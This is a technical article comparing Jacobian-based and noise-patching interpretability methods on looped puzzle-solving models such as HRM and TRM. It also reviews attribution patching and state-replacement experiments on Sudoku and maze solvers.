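∂z(n) / ∂z(0) = J(n−1) · … · J(1) · J(0)

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses this product for looped models. The factors differ because the state changes from step to step. In HRM and TRM, z must include both z_L and z_H, because a change to z_L can affect a later z_L directly or through z_H.

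Stretch factors close to 1 can still have a large effect over many steps because they multiply. If every step shrinks a change to 0.9 of its size, about 3% is left after Huginn's 32 steps, and if every step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 21-fold. A standard summary is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the logarithm of the total stretch, divided by the number of steps. The exponent is negative for directions in which changes shrink and positive for those in which they grow, and the same state usually has directions of both kinds.

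On a grid, the product also adds up the routes between cells. Over two steps, the influence of v on u passes through every possible intermediate cell w:

J[u, v] = sum over w of J(1)[u, w] · J(0)[w, v]

If one step connects only adjacent cells, ten steps can connect cells ten apart. A cell can therefore influence the whole grid by the end of the run even if the kernel looks local over one step. Effects along different routes can cancel, so multiplying the one-step tables of norms gives only an upper bound on the influence over several steps. The actual influence is the norm of the product of the full one-step Jacobians.

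Part of each cell's influence on itself comes from the architecture. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a one-step Jacobian in which each half of the block contributes the identity matrix plus its own derivative, along with normalisation factors. The identity matrix passes a cell's state through unchanged, so K[v, v] can be large even if the layer computes nothing useful at v.

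### Why small noise gives the same answer

Suppose we add noise σε at cell v, where ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If σ is small, the i-th number at cell u changes by approximately

σ · ( J_i1 ε_1 + J_i2 ε_2 + … )

Now square this and average over many draws. The product of two different random numbers, such as ε_1 ε_2, averages to 0, and each squared random number averages to 1. What remains is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i. Adding up all 512 rows gives

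average of ‖ change at u ‖² ≈ σ² · K[u, v]²

The error in this approximation shrinks faster than σ² as σ goes to zero. So if the network is smooth and both methods use the same cells, steps and puzzles, they have to agree in the limit. There is also an easy test of whether a given σ is small enough: halving it should cut the average squared change to a quarter. If it doesn't, the noise has probably left the range in which the Jacobian predicts its effect. (The test can also fail for extremely small noise, because the 16-bit numbers common in neural networks keep only about three significant digits.)

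Miyanishi and Morimura record the length of the change rather than its square. For small Gaussian noise, the average length is between 80% and 100% of σK, and it is lowest when the response at u lies along a single direction. Taking the square root of the average squared length removes this discrepancy.

Differences between summary scores can matter much more. Miyanishi and Morimura's locality score for noise takes one source cell and measures the share of its total effect that stays in the neighbourhood. Their score for Jacobians takes one target cell u and divides K[u, u] by the sum of K[u, v] over all v. This gives the share of the target's sensitivity that comes from its own earlier state, so neighbouring cells don't count towards it.

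These scores can rank the same two models in opposite order. Suppose nine cells form a ring. In model A, each cell influences only itself and its two neighbours, all with strength 1. In model B, each cell influences itself with strength 6 and every other cell with strength 1. The own-cell share is 1/3 (0.33) for A and 6/14 (0.43) for B, so B looks more local. But the share that stays within one cell of the source is 1 for A and only 8/14 (0.57) for B. Because the rankings differ even without noise, one should compute the same score from both tables before attributing a disagreement between the two methods to the size of the noise.

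Miyanishi and Morimura themselves treat their Jacobian results for HRM and TRM as structural checks and base their causal claims on finite noise.

### A loop with one number

A loop that updates a single number shows how inaccurate a linear estimate can be. The update is z ← tanh(2z), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. z settles at 0.9575 from any positive start and at −0.9575 from any negative start. Zero is also a fixed point, but even the slightest push sends z away from it.

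At 0.9575, the derivative of one step is 0.166. Ten steps therefore multiply a tiny change by 0.166 to the tenth power, which leaves about 2 parts in 100 million. At zero the derivative is 2, so ten steps multiply a tiny change by 1,024. The table compares these linear estimates with what actually happens:

| Starting state | Push | Linear estimate of the change after ten steps | Actual change after ten steps |
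|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9575 | −0.9 | −0.000000015 | −0.000012 |
| 0.9575 | −1.0 | −0.000000016 | −1.915 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1024 | 0.1019 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.024 | 0.726 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 10.24 | 0.956 |

A push of −0.9 moves the state to 0.0575, just above zero. The state then climbs through 0.11, 0.23, 0.42 and 0.69 back to 0.9575. The linear estimate is too small by a factor of about 800, but it correctly predicts that the push dies out. A push of −1.0 moves the state just below zero and into the other basin, so it ends at −0.9575, even though the linear estimate is almost the same as for the first push. The derivative at 0.9575 describes the loop's behavior near that point and contains no information about where the basin ends.

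Near zero the error goes the other way. The estimate is within half a percent for a push of 0.0001, but more than ten times too large for a push of 0.01, because tanh can't exceed 1. A single step from zero turns a push of 0.01 into 0.019997, almost exactly the predicted 0.02. The estimate fails only because the loop keeps doubling the change until it reaches the range where tanh flattens out.

### Attribution patching

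Researchers have tested linear estimates most thoroughly on ordinary language models, where the method has the name attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching, which needs a separate run for every site. The estimate for a site is

(new activation − old activation) · (gradient of the output score at the old activation)

The gradient is a Jacobian with one output, such as the score of the correct word. Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the old and new activations at every site, and one backward pass to get all the gradients. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster.

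Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). This suggests it may be bad for HRM and TRM, where researchers usually study the whole vector at a cell. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then checking them with more rigorous methods. With this approach, underestimating an important component does more harm than overestimating an unimportant one, because researchers will check a high estimate and find the error, but they won't check an estimate near zero.

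In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method from components to the connections between them. They removed the connections with the lowest estimated effects and reported better results than the existing automated methods, which used actual patching.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, then looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, but it missed some in two kinds of cases.

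A Jacobian can mispredict the effect of a finite change when attention is saturated. Attention weights are computed from scores by softmax, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.001 and a patch raises its score by 6.9. The gradient predicts that the weight will rise by 0.007, but it rises to about 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 here. It also found that 90% of the effect of patching a whole state remained when the attention weights were frozen. Saturation may therefore matter less when patching whole states than when patching the queries and keys from which a model computes its attention scores.

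A gradient can also miss a component's effect when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output directly by 1.00 and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, removing the gradient through a different layer each time, so the two effects don't offset each other in every estimate. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

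### How large the errors are, and whether corrections help

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error directly. If δ is the change in the activation, then

actual effect − linear estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ

H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on these components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

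Most of the error came from the network after the patched component, not from the component. In three model families, the curvature of the output score was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is a reason to expect similar errors in recurrent models, where an early state passes through the same nonlinear block many times.

The second-order term takes one extra backward pass to compute. Adding it reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task with Gemma-2-2B. But it raised the error from 22% to 47% on another task with the 410-million-parameter Pythia, because the change in activation was too large for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller ones reduced the error to 18%. On tasks that required recalling facts, errors were still between 32% and 64% with the five-part version.

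Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second-order term relative to the linear estimate to flag components for which the linear estimate may be inaccurate. On the small Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

In the tanh loop, the second-order correction barely improves the estimate. For the push of −1.0 over ten steps, it changes the estimate from −0.000000016 to −0.000000054, while the actual change is −1.915. The warning ratio is 2.3, far above the threshold, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. But the ratio is also 2.1 for the push of −0.9, which doesn't flip the answer, so the ratio can't be used to tell which of the two pushes will flip it.

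Integrated gradients, another correction, averages the gradient at several points between the old activation and the new one. With enough points, it recovers the exact effect of changing that activation. But in the tanh loop, 99.9% of the change from the push of −1.0 comes between 0.01 and −0.01, which is 2% of the path. At most one of ten evenly spaced points can fall there, so integrated gradients can easily miss a basin boundary.

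Variants of this method don't always produce the same circuits. Méloux and colleagues compared one that averages gradients between two inputs with one that averages them between two sets of internal activations. On a task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both produced circuits with an error of 0.20, but the first variant's circuits had an overlap of 0.57 with the median circuit across all seven configurations, compared with 0.10 for the second's.

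Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. They therefore patch those few components exactly and use the measured errors to correct the estimates for the others. Applying this method to a puzzle solver would first require checking that the errors are as consistent across puzzles, since the same cell can play a different role in each.

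How well a Jacobian predicts a finite change also depends on the output score. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. A linear estimate is therefore more likely to be accurate for a change in logits than for a change in probability.

### The case for derivatives

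Even with these errors, derivatives can do things that would take far more compute with noise. A full HRM run has 96 updates, which gives 7,776 combinations of update and cell on an 81-cell Sudoku. Adding noise at each combination separately takes 7,776 runs for a single draw at a single noise size. One backward pass through the unrolled run gives the gradient of a chosen output score at all of them. (HRM's training blocks gradients between segments, but a researcher can leave them unblocked for analysis.) The score must be smooth, so a researcher could use the logit of the correct digit, for example, but not accuracy.

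The Jacobian saves less computation when the goal is a complete map between cells. A noisy run disturbs one source and shows the effect on every target, whereas a backward pass starts from one target and gives its sensitivity to every source. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) estimates Jacobians by sending random Gaussian vectors backwards through the network. By the same algebra as for small noise, the average squared length of the vector that arrives at v is K[u, v]². A Sudoku map takes 81 backward passes per random draw, the same as the number of noisy runs. But each backward pass also covers every earlier step, while a noise experiment would need another 81 runs for each one.

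Derivatives also avoid two of the problems with noise. They don't require choosing σ, and they are computed at states the model actually reaches, so they don't measure how it malfunctions on unfamiliar input. However, they describe the model only in the immediate surroundings of those states.

Finally, a Jacobian gives specific directions in which to change the state. A gradient identifies the direction in which a small change affects the output most, whereas only a small part of Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions usually lies along any particular direction. A researcher can then push the state a finite distance along the gradient and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes edits of this kind, using directions from an average Jacobian.

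### One input or an average over many

A Jacobian describes one run on one input. Researchers often want a statement about the model in general, so they average Jacobians over many inputs, and effects of opposite sign can then cancel. Suppose the state consists of two numbers. A step always leaves the second unchanged, but it multiplies the first by 3 on half of all mazes and by −3 on the rest. The average Jacobian multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 1, so the first looks irrelevant even though its effect is three times as large as the second's on every maze.

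Ostrow and colleagues analyse this problem in language models and warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They define context coherence as the length of the average response to a push divided by the average length of the responses. It is 1 if the model responds in the same way on every input and 0 if the responses cancel completely. In the maze example, it is 0 for the first number and 1 for the second. The averages they study also run over positions in the text, so an effect that changes sign from one token to the next can also cancel. A direction stands out in such an average only if its effect is large and consistent.

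Removing the sign before averaging fixes this problem. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate first, and *JLD* (2026), which uses Jacobians to measure how different two images look, squares the responses first. Averaging Frobenius norms computed separately for each puzzle also works, because a norm is never negative. In the maze example, the root of the average squared effect is correctly 3 for the first number and 1 for the second. These methods lose the direction of the response, which doesn't matter for mapping how far a cell's influence reaches. But an edit meant to have the same effect on every input needs a consistent direction, and the average Jacobian is useful for finding one because it averages out inconsistent ones.

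## Where do noise patching and Jacobians disagree in small puzzle-solving models?

Noise patching and Jacobians disagree about HRM on mazes and Sudoku. Miyanishi and Morimura applied both methods to the released checkpoints (saved trained weights) of HRM and TRM to test the usual account of the two states, in which z_L makes local moves and z_H holds a global plan. Under that account, a disturbance to z_H should spread widely over the grid, while a disturbance to z_L should stay near its source. In the noise experiments, z_H was at least as local as z_L in all six combinations of model and task. But in HRM's Jacobians for mazes and Sudoku, z_L was clearly more local.

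Other work had already cast doubt on the importance of the two levels. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that the two-level design gave HRM little advantage over a Transformer of similar size and attributed much of the performance to the outer loop over segments. Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent Transformer with only one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Neither result settles what z_H does inside HRM, since a model can divide the work between two states even if one would have been enough.

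### The noise results

The largest gap is in TRM on mazes. When Miyanishi and Morimura added noise to z_H at one cell, 0.580 of the total change stayed within one step of that cell along the solution path. For z_L the share was 0.032, barely above the 0.026 that an even spread would give.

Sudoku shows much less. In HRM, the scores are 0.374 for z_H (95% confidence interval 0.370 to 0.377) and 0.371 for z_L (0.368 to 0.374), which is a tie because the intervals overlap. In TRM, they are 0.193 and 0.154, which are distinguishable but not far above the baseline of 0.111. On ARC-AGI, the high-level state scored 0.619 in HRM and 0.754 in TRM, against baselines of 0.384 and 0.314. These two scores can't be used to compare the models because HRM ran on the second edition of ARC-AGI and TRM on the first.

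Miyanishi and Morimura also tracked the effect of noise in z_H into a later cycle. In TRM, the local share fell from 0.580 to 0.039 on mazes and from 0.754 to 0.434 on ARC-AGI, but rose slightly on Sudoku, from 0.193 to 0.210. They conclude that z_H writes local summaries within a cycle and that repeated cycles spread them over the grid. HRM's Jacobians are consistent with this. Between successive pairs of updates, the share of a cell's high-level sensitivity that comes from its own earlier high-level state drops from 0.900 to 0.462 on mazes and from 0.480 to 0.218 on Sudoku. Both methods therefore mostly show influence broadening over time, but their results differ on how far it reaches within a cycle.

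### The Jacobian results

The table shows the noise scores for z_H next to the Jacobian scores for both states. A Jacobian score is the share of a cell's sensitivity that comes from the same cell at the earlier step.

| Model and task | Noise baseline | Noise, z_H | Jacobian, low-level output | Jacobian, high-level output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 0.026 | 0.373 | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.374 | 0.289 | 0.205 |
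| HRM, ARC-AGI | 0.384 | 0.619 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| TRM, mazes | 0.026 | 0.580 | 0.576 | 0.701 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.372 | 0.368 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | 0.314 | 0.754 | 0.632 | 0.681 |

In HRM, the low-level output is more local than the high-level output by a factor of 1.47 on mazes and 1.41 on Sudoku. Both differences are clear, with narrow confidence intervals. In TRM, the high-level output is more local on mazes, as in the noise experiments, and the two outputs are nearly tied on Sudoku. On ARC-AGI, the confidence intervals for the two outputs overlap in both models.

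The two methods therefore disagree about ranking only in HRM, and on Sudoku one shows a clear difference while the other shows a tie. Both are also evidence against z_H spreading every change evenly over the grid. An even spread would give z_H a Jacobian score of 1/81 on Sudoku, or about 0.012, but its score is 0.205.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The noise score is the share of one source's effects that fall within a whole neighbourhood, while the Jacobian score is the share of one target's sensitivity that comes from the cell itself. Such a difference alone can reverse a ranking, as it did in the ring of nine cells.

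The paper's appendix has a second Jacobian measure that comes closer to the noise score. It divides the average influence between cells in the same segment (a box, a corridor or an object) by the average influence between cells in different segments, then divides that ratio by 1 plus the own-cell share so that it doesn't merely repeat the first measure. On mazes, HRM's low-level output scores 7.35 and its high-level output scores 4.35. On Sudoku, the scores are 4.66 and 3.99. Counting whole segments therefore doesn't change the Jacobian's ranking of the two outputs on either task. On ARC-AGI, the own-cell shares were tied, but the segment scores favour the high-level output, 3.17 to 2.57.

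For Sudoku, we can convert the segment score into a rough estimate of how much influence stays inside the 3×3 box. Undoing the last division for HRM's low-level output gives a ratio of about 6.0. A box has 9 cells and the rest of the grid has 72, so the box's share is 9 × 6.0 / (9 × 6.0 + 72), or 0.43. The same calculation for the other outputs gives:

| Sudoku | Share inside the box, noise | Share inside the box, Jacobian (estimated) |
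|---|---|---|
| HRM, z_L | 0.371 | 0.43 |
| HRM, z_H | 0.374 | 0.38 |
| TRM, z_L | 0.154 | 0.58 |
| TRM, z_H | 0.193 | 0.57 |

On this common scale, the two methods nearly agree for HRM's high-level state. The reversed ranking comes from the low-level state, where noise spreads somewhat further than the Jacobian implies. So most of the apparent conflict between the methods for HRM on Sudoku is small.

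The two methods disagree much more in TRM, even though the rankings looked compatible there. More than half of the influence stays in the box when measured with Jacobians, but less than a fifth does when measured with noise. Comparing z_H with z_L hides this disagreement because both noise scores are low.

TRM's low-level state on mazes shows the same discrepancy without conversion. In the Jacobian, a cell's own earlier state accounts for 0.576 of its sensitivity. When noise is added to a cell, only 0.032 of the resulting change occurs in that cell and its neighbours on the path. If the noise were small enough for the Jacobian to describe its effect, both figures could be right only if a few cells were extremely sensitive to the whole maze and received most of the change. Miyanishi and Morimura link the flat noise map to TRM's use of one network for both kinds of update. But the Jacobian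 comes from the same shared weights and is far from flat, so weight sharing can't fully explain the flat noise map.

Differences in set-up could still explain some of the mismatch. The two Jacobians are labeled by the affected state, so their source state and step may differ from those in the noise experiments. The sample sizes also differ. The Jacobians use 191 examples for HRM on mazes, 530 for TRM on mazes and 100 in each other case, while the noise experiments use 30 to 50.

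### Rows, columns and boxes

A Sudoku solver has to compare each cell with the others in its row, column and box, so Miyanishi and Morimura asked how much of the influence between different cells comes from cells in the same row, column or box. They labelled each pair of cells as sharing a box, a row outside the box, a column outside the box, or none of these. Of the 80 other cells, 8 share a given cell's box, 6 share only its row, 6 share only its column, and 60 share none of these. If influence were spread evenly, the shares would be 0.100, 0.075, 0.075 and 0.750.

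In HRM's low-level Jacobian, about 25% of the influence between different cells is between cells in the same column. A cell in the same column is therefore about four times as influential as the average cell outside that column. In the noise maps, however, every category stays near its baseline in both models.

The flat noise maps also affect how to read the locality scores, because they suggest that noise leaving its source cell spreads evenly over the other 80 cells. If so, the other eight cells in the box receive only a tenth of the noise that leaves. For z_H in HRM to reach a box share of 0.374, the source cell must then hold about 0.30 of the total change, leaving about 0.07 for those eight cells. The high score on Sudoku therefore mostly reflects noise that stayed in the source cell, and is poor evidence that z_H writes information to the surrounding box.

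Miyanishi and Morimura also compared a third method, which uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. At each level, Miyanishi and Morimura set the 30 features with the largest total effect to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the output logits changed at every non-clue cell. The row, column and box shares again stayed near the baseline.

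They infer that sensitivity to Sudoku's rules is a collective property of the whole representation, not of individual features or single noise channels. This is a reasonable explanation for the feature result, since each feature is a small part of the state and choosing those with the largest total effect may favour features that act everywhere. But it doesn't explain the noise result, because Gaussian noise disturbs all 512 numbers at a cell, and the Frobenius norm likewise sums over all of them. Both methods also take one source cell at a time, so the Jacobian would also have missed a pattern that existed only when several cells changed together.

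### Features and Jacobians at the same cell

A few individual features lined up with specific parts of a puzzle. Removing one feature in HRM mainly affected two corridors of a maze, and removing another mainly affected two boxes of a Sudoku. Many other influential features did not line up as clearly.

To see whether the features and the Jacobian mark the same cells as local, Miyanishi and Morimura correlated the two locality measures position by position:

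| Model and task | Positions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 10,966 | 0.008 |
| TRM, mazes | 114 | 0.016 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 8,100 | 0.478 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 8,100 | 0.026 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI | 2,652 | 0.152 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | 1,768 | 0.510 |

Even at the highest correlation, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, and in three of the six cases the two are practically unrelated. Neither measure can therefore stand in for the other, and the moderate agreement for HRM on Sudoku can't be assumed for TRM on the same puzzles. This doesn't show that either measure is wrong, since the feature measure concerns whole segments and the Jacobian measure concerns single cells.

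### The same split in a 3D model

Miyanishi and Morimura found a second disagreement outside the puzzle solvers, in MTU3D, a large model that locates objects in 3D scans of rooms. They used 30 indoor scenes from the ScanNet dataset. The positions are objects instead of grid cells, and an object's neighbourhood contains roughly its seven nearest neighbours. An even spread would give a locality score of 0.359.

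Attention and input corruption agree at the point where MTU3D passes visual features to the part that identifies the object. Attention in the first layer scores 0.438, and corrupting one object's input features gives 0.479. Inside the four-layer encoder that follows, attention and the Jacobian remain well above the baseline. But when Miyanishi and Morimura restored states at each layer and measured which objects recovered, the result stayed at the baseline in all four layers. They conclude that a model can have a built-in preference for nearby objects without this preference producing local causal effects.

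The result supports their general warning that attention patterns and derivatives don't necessarily predict what an intervention will do. But the comparison between noise and Jacobians is confounded, because they corrupted an object's features at the input but restored a state in a corrupted run inside the encoder. Corruption and restoration can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, as the earlier toy models showed. A fairer test of the encoder's Jacobian would add noise of increasing size to one object in an otherwise clean run.

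The averages also hide large differences between objects. In two example scenes of 27 objects each, setting an object's features to zero had 73% to 95% of its effect nearby for some objects and only 3% to 7% for others.

Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the spread from local to global in HRM and TRM is tied to their recursive updates, because MTU3D, which is not recurrent, has no comparable pattern. This evidence is weak, because MTU3D is only one model and also differs from HRM and TRM in size, task and training. Comparing two puzzle solvers of the same size, one recurrent and one not, would test the idea directly.

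### Is finite size the reason for the disagreement?

Miyanishi and Morimura base their causal claims on noise patching because it actually changes the state and then continues the run. They treat the Jacobian as a description of how cells connect near an undisturbed state. This distinction is sound in principle, since a derivative can give a very poor estimate of the effect of a change large enough to alter an answer.

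But their results don't show that the size of the change makes the two methods disagree. Showing that would require computing the noise map at a range of noise levels, from very small noise, where it has to match the Jacobian if everything else is the same, up to the calibrated size. They don't report this comparison. An intervention's strength as causal evidence also doesn't depend on its size. Adding tiny noise is an intervention too, and a correctly computed Jacobian predicts its result.

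There is indirect evidence that the size of the noise matters in TRM. By the calculation used for HRM above, a noised Sudoku cell in TRM changes only about five to nine times as much as the average other cell. In TRM's Jacobians, a cell's own influence is about 47 times that of the average other cell. Large noise would shrink the ratio in this way, because the noised cell is the first to reach the ceiling that TRM's normalisation sets. Miyanishi and Morimura describe several of TRM's channels between states or cycles on Sudoku as broad or as having hit a noise ceiling.

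A simple ceiling can't also explain HRM's result. A noised cell in HRM still changes roughly 35 times as much as the average other cell, and the other cells can hardly have reached a limit that the noised cell hasn't. Something else must have removed the column pattern in HRM.

Noise calibration may add to the gap between z_L and z_H. If z_L, which the output head doesn't read, needed stronger noise to produce the same self-drop, its map would be more likely to be distorted by ceiling effects and malfunctions. Part of the contrast between 0.580 and 0.032 in TRM could come from this difference. Publishing the local share of both states at several matched noise sizes would show how much.

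Running the model with noise also leaves the problem of attributing effects to components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as a way to do this by estimating each component's natural indirect effect, the part of an effect that passes through that component. The paper examines the interaction effects hidden in these estimates. A Sudoku deduction often depends on several cells at once, so a map built by disturbing one cell at a time may misstate how the model combines them. The Jacobian has the same limitation, so this problem is no reason to prefer it over noise.

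### Could the noise be missing real structure?

The opposite of Miyanishi and Morimura's interpretation is also possible. The column pattern in HRM's Jacobian may reflect how the model solves Sudoku, and noise in random directions may fail to reveal it. Comparing cells in the same column is clearly useful for solving Sudoku, and it would be a strange coincidence if the derivatives followed the rules of the game for no reason.

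The noise's random direction alone can't explain the disagreement, because a map made with small random noise would show the same columns as the Jacobian. The pattern can disappear only if the noise is large enough to change how the model responds. Large noise may, for example, interfere with the attention that normally connects cells in a column, much as noise disrupted the name movers in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. Nobody has tested whether this happens in HRM.

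*One Model, Two Roles* (2026), a study of another Sudoku solver, shows that finite interventions can reveal constraint structure when they target it. The solver is a recurrent Transformer that uses the same weights for its low-level and high-level updates. The experimenters blocked or blurred attention rather than changing the states directly, and they defined a cell's peers as the 20 cells that share its row, column or box. They tested five independently trained copies on the same 1,000 puzzles. Disrupting attention in the low-level updates raised the number of rule violations per wrong cell.

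This fits the reading that low-level updates, where HRM's Jacobian also shows the column pattern, compare cells along Sudoku's lines. However, the model is not HRM, and a comparison testing whether the choice of cells matters fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The interventions also weren't symmetrical, because the experimenters disrupted every low-level update but spared the last high-level update of each cycle. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the flat noise maps as proof that constraint structure has no causal role in such models.

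A direct test would use the same puzzles, steps and source states for both methods, and compute the same score from both maps. It would start with noise small enough to pass the halving test described earlier, then increase it gradually. If columns stand out at first and fade as the noise grows, the size of the noise explains the disagreement. If they are missing even at the smallest size, the two original experiments must have measured different connections or averaged them differently. Repeating the larger changes with states from relabelled Sudokus in place of noise would then separate the effect of a large change from the effect of an unnatural one.

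So far, all of these locality results come from one preprint, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. Rodrigues and Kang, who also worked with HRM's released Sudoku and maze checkpoints, call the study complementary to theirs but do not remeasure locality. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a looped language model called Loopie, mentions in a survey of earlier work that locality measurements show how repeated local updates build up global puzzle structure, but it does not retest this.

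## What do zeroing, freezing and swapping whole states show that noise does not?

Noise can show that a state's content mattered and where the damage spread, but not what the content was. If noise in z_H ruins a Sudoku solution, the state might have held the digits, a record of which cells were still undecided, or only something the next update needs to work properly. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers replace the whole state with one they choose. Rodrigues and Kang tried four kinds of replacement on HRM's released Sudoku and maze checkpoints.

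### Four ways to replace a state

Zeroing sets every number in the state to 0. If the answer gets worse, the run depended on something about the state at that moment, though the cause may be the unfamiliar zeros rather than the missing content. Zeroing disrupts HRM less than many networks because HRM's updates add the states together, so when z_H is all zeros, the next low-level update still receives z_L and the puzzle.

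Freezing lets a state develop normally up to a chosen point and then holds it fixed while the rest of the model continues. This tests whether later changes to the state matter. The output head reads only z_H, so freezing z_H also fixes the final answer at that point, which is close to stopping the run early. Freezing z_L is a more interesting test because z_H keeps updating and may or may not depend on further changes to z_L.

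A time shift moves a state to an earlier or later point in a run on the same puzzle. The model itself produced the state, so only its timing is unusual. If a late z_H still works in an early position, the state has kept a compatible format throughout the run. If the shift also improves the answer, the late state probably holds more of the solution than the early one it replaced.

Donor patching inserts the state from a different puzzle. It is the only one of the four interventions that gives the experimenter a second answer to look for, the donor puzzle's solution. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about 9 of the 81 cells. If the inserted state only scrambles the computation, the output will match each puzzle's solution on about 9 cells, but if the state carries the donor's solution, the output will match that solution on many more.

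*ChronoVision* (2026) gives an example from outside puzzle solving, in a model that puts images in chronological order. Pasting hidden states from a run with a wrong order into a correct run shifted the model's written reasoning towards that particular wrong order, and the reverse swap shifted it towards the correct order. Noise could also have caused errors, but there is no reason to expect it to produce that specific wrong order.

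### What HRM's states hold on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang switched off early stopping and ran all 16 segments, which they call steps and number from 0 to 15. They scored Sudoku by the share of correct cells and mazes by the share of outputs with a valid path from start to goal. The table gives the change in percentage points from an undisturbed run.

| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Mazes, z_H | Mazes, z_L |
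|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeroed in segment 12 only | −13.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Zeroed in segment 15 only | −26.0 | −1.0 at worst | −38.5 | −4.5 at worst |
| Frozen from segment 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Donor state in segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state in segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

On Sudoku, zeroing z_H lowers performance more the later it happens, from 6.8 points in segment 0 to 26.0 in segment 15. Freezing z_H near the start lowers performance by 9.1 points, but by segment 8 freezing has little effect. One would expect both patterns if z_H holds a solution that improves over the run.

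The donor results are much stronger evidence. Replacing z_H in segment 15 with another puzzle's z_H lowers accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, almost exactly the one in nine cells that two unrelated solutions share. Random digits would score about the same, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model is producing the donor's answer. But Rodrigues and Kang report that the output moved towards the donor's constraints at every stage they tested, and even overwrote some of the recipient's own clues. They average only accuracy on the recipient puzzle, and illustrate the movement towards the donor with a single worked case. The average share of cells that match the donor's solution would make the result easier to judge.

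After a swap in segment 4, accuracy ends at only 17.7%, even though the model has eleven more segments and the recipient's clues enter at every low-level update. Zeroing z_H, even as late as segment 12, lowers accuracy by 13 points. HRM can apparently refill an empty z_H far better than it can discard a wrong one, which makes sense if each update improves whatever solution z_H already holds. A researcher who only zeroed the early states would greatly underestimate how much their content can influence the answer.

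Shifting z_H in time had small effects. Moving it from segments 9, 12 and 15 back to segment 2 raised accuracy by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 points, while moving it from segment 10 forward to segments 13 to 15 lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Rodrigues and Kang take this as confirmation that z_H improves steadily. The directions of the changes support this reading, but their sizes fit it less well, because the state from segment 15 should have helped most and it helped least. A late state moved to segment 2 also goes through 13 more segments of processing, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

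### Why zeroing every time costs less than zeroing once

Zeroing z_H in every segment causes a 19.3-point drop, but zeroing it only in the last segment causes a 26.0-point drop. Rodrigues and Kang don't explain the difference, although their results rule out some explanations.

The zeros must go in before the last high-level update of the segment, because accuracy dropped only to 55.8%. If the zeros had reached the output head, every cell would have gotten the same digit, and accuracy would have dropped by about 70 points to 11%. The final segment therefore rebuilt a good part of the answer from z_L and the puzzle.

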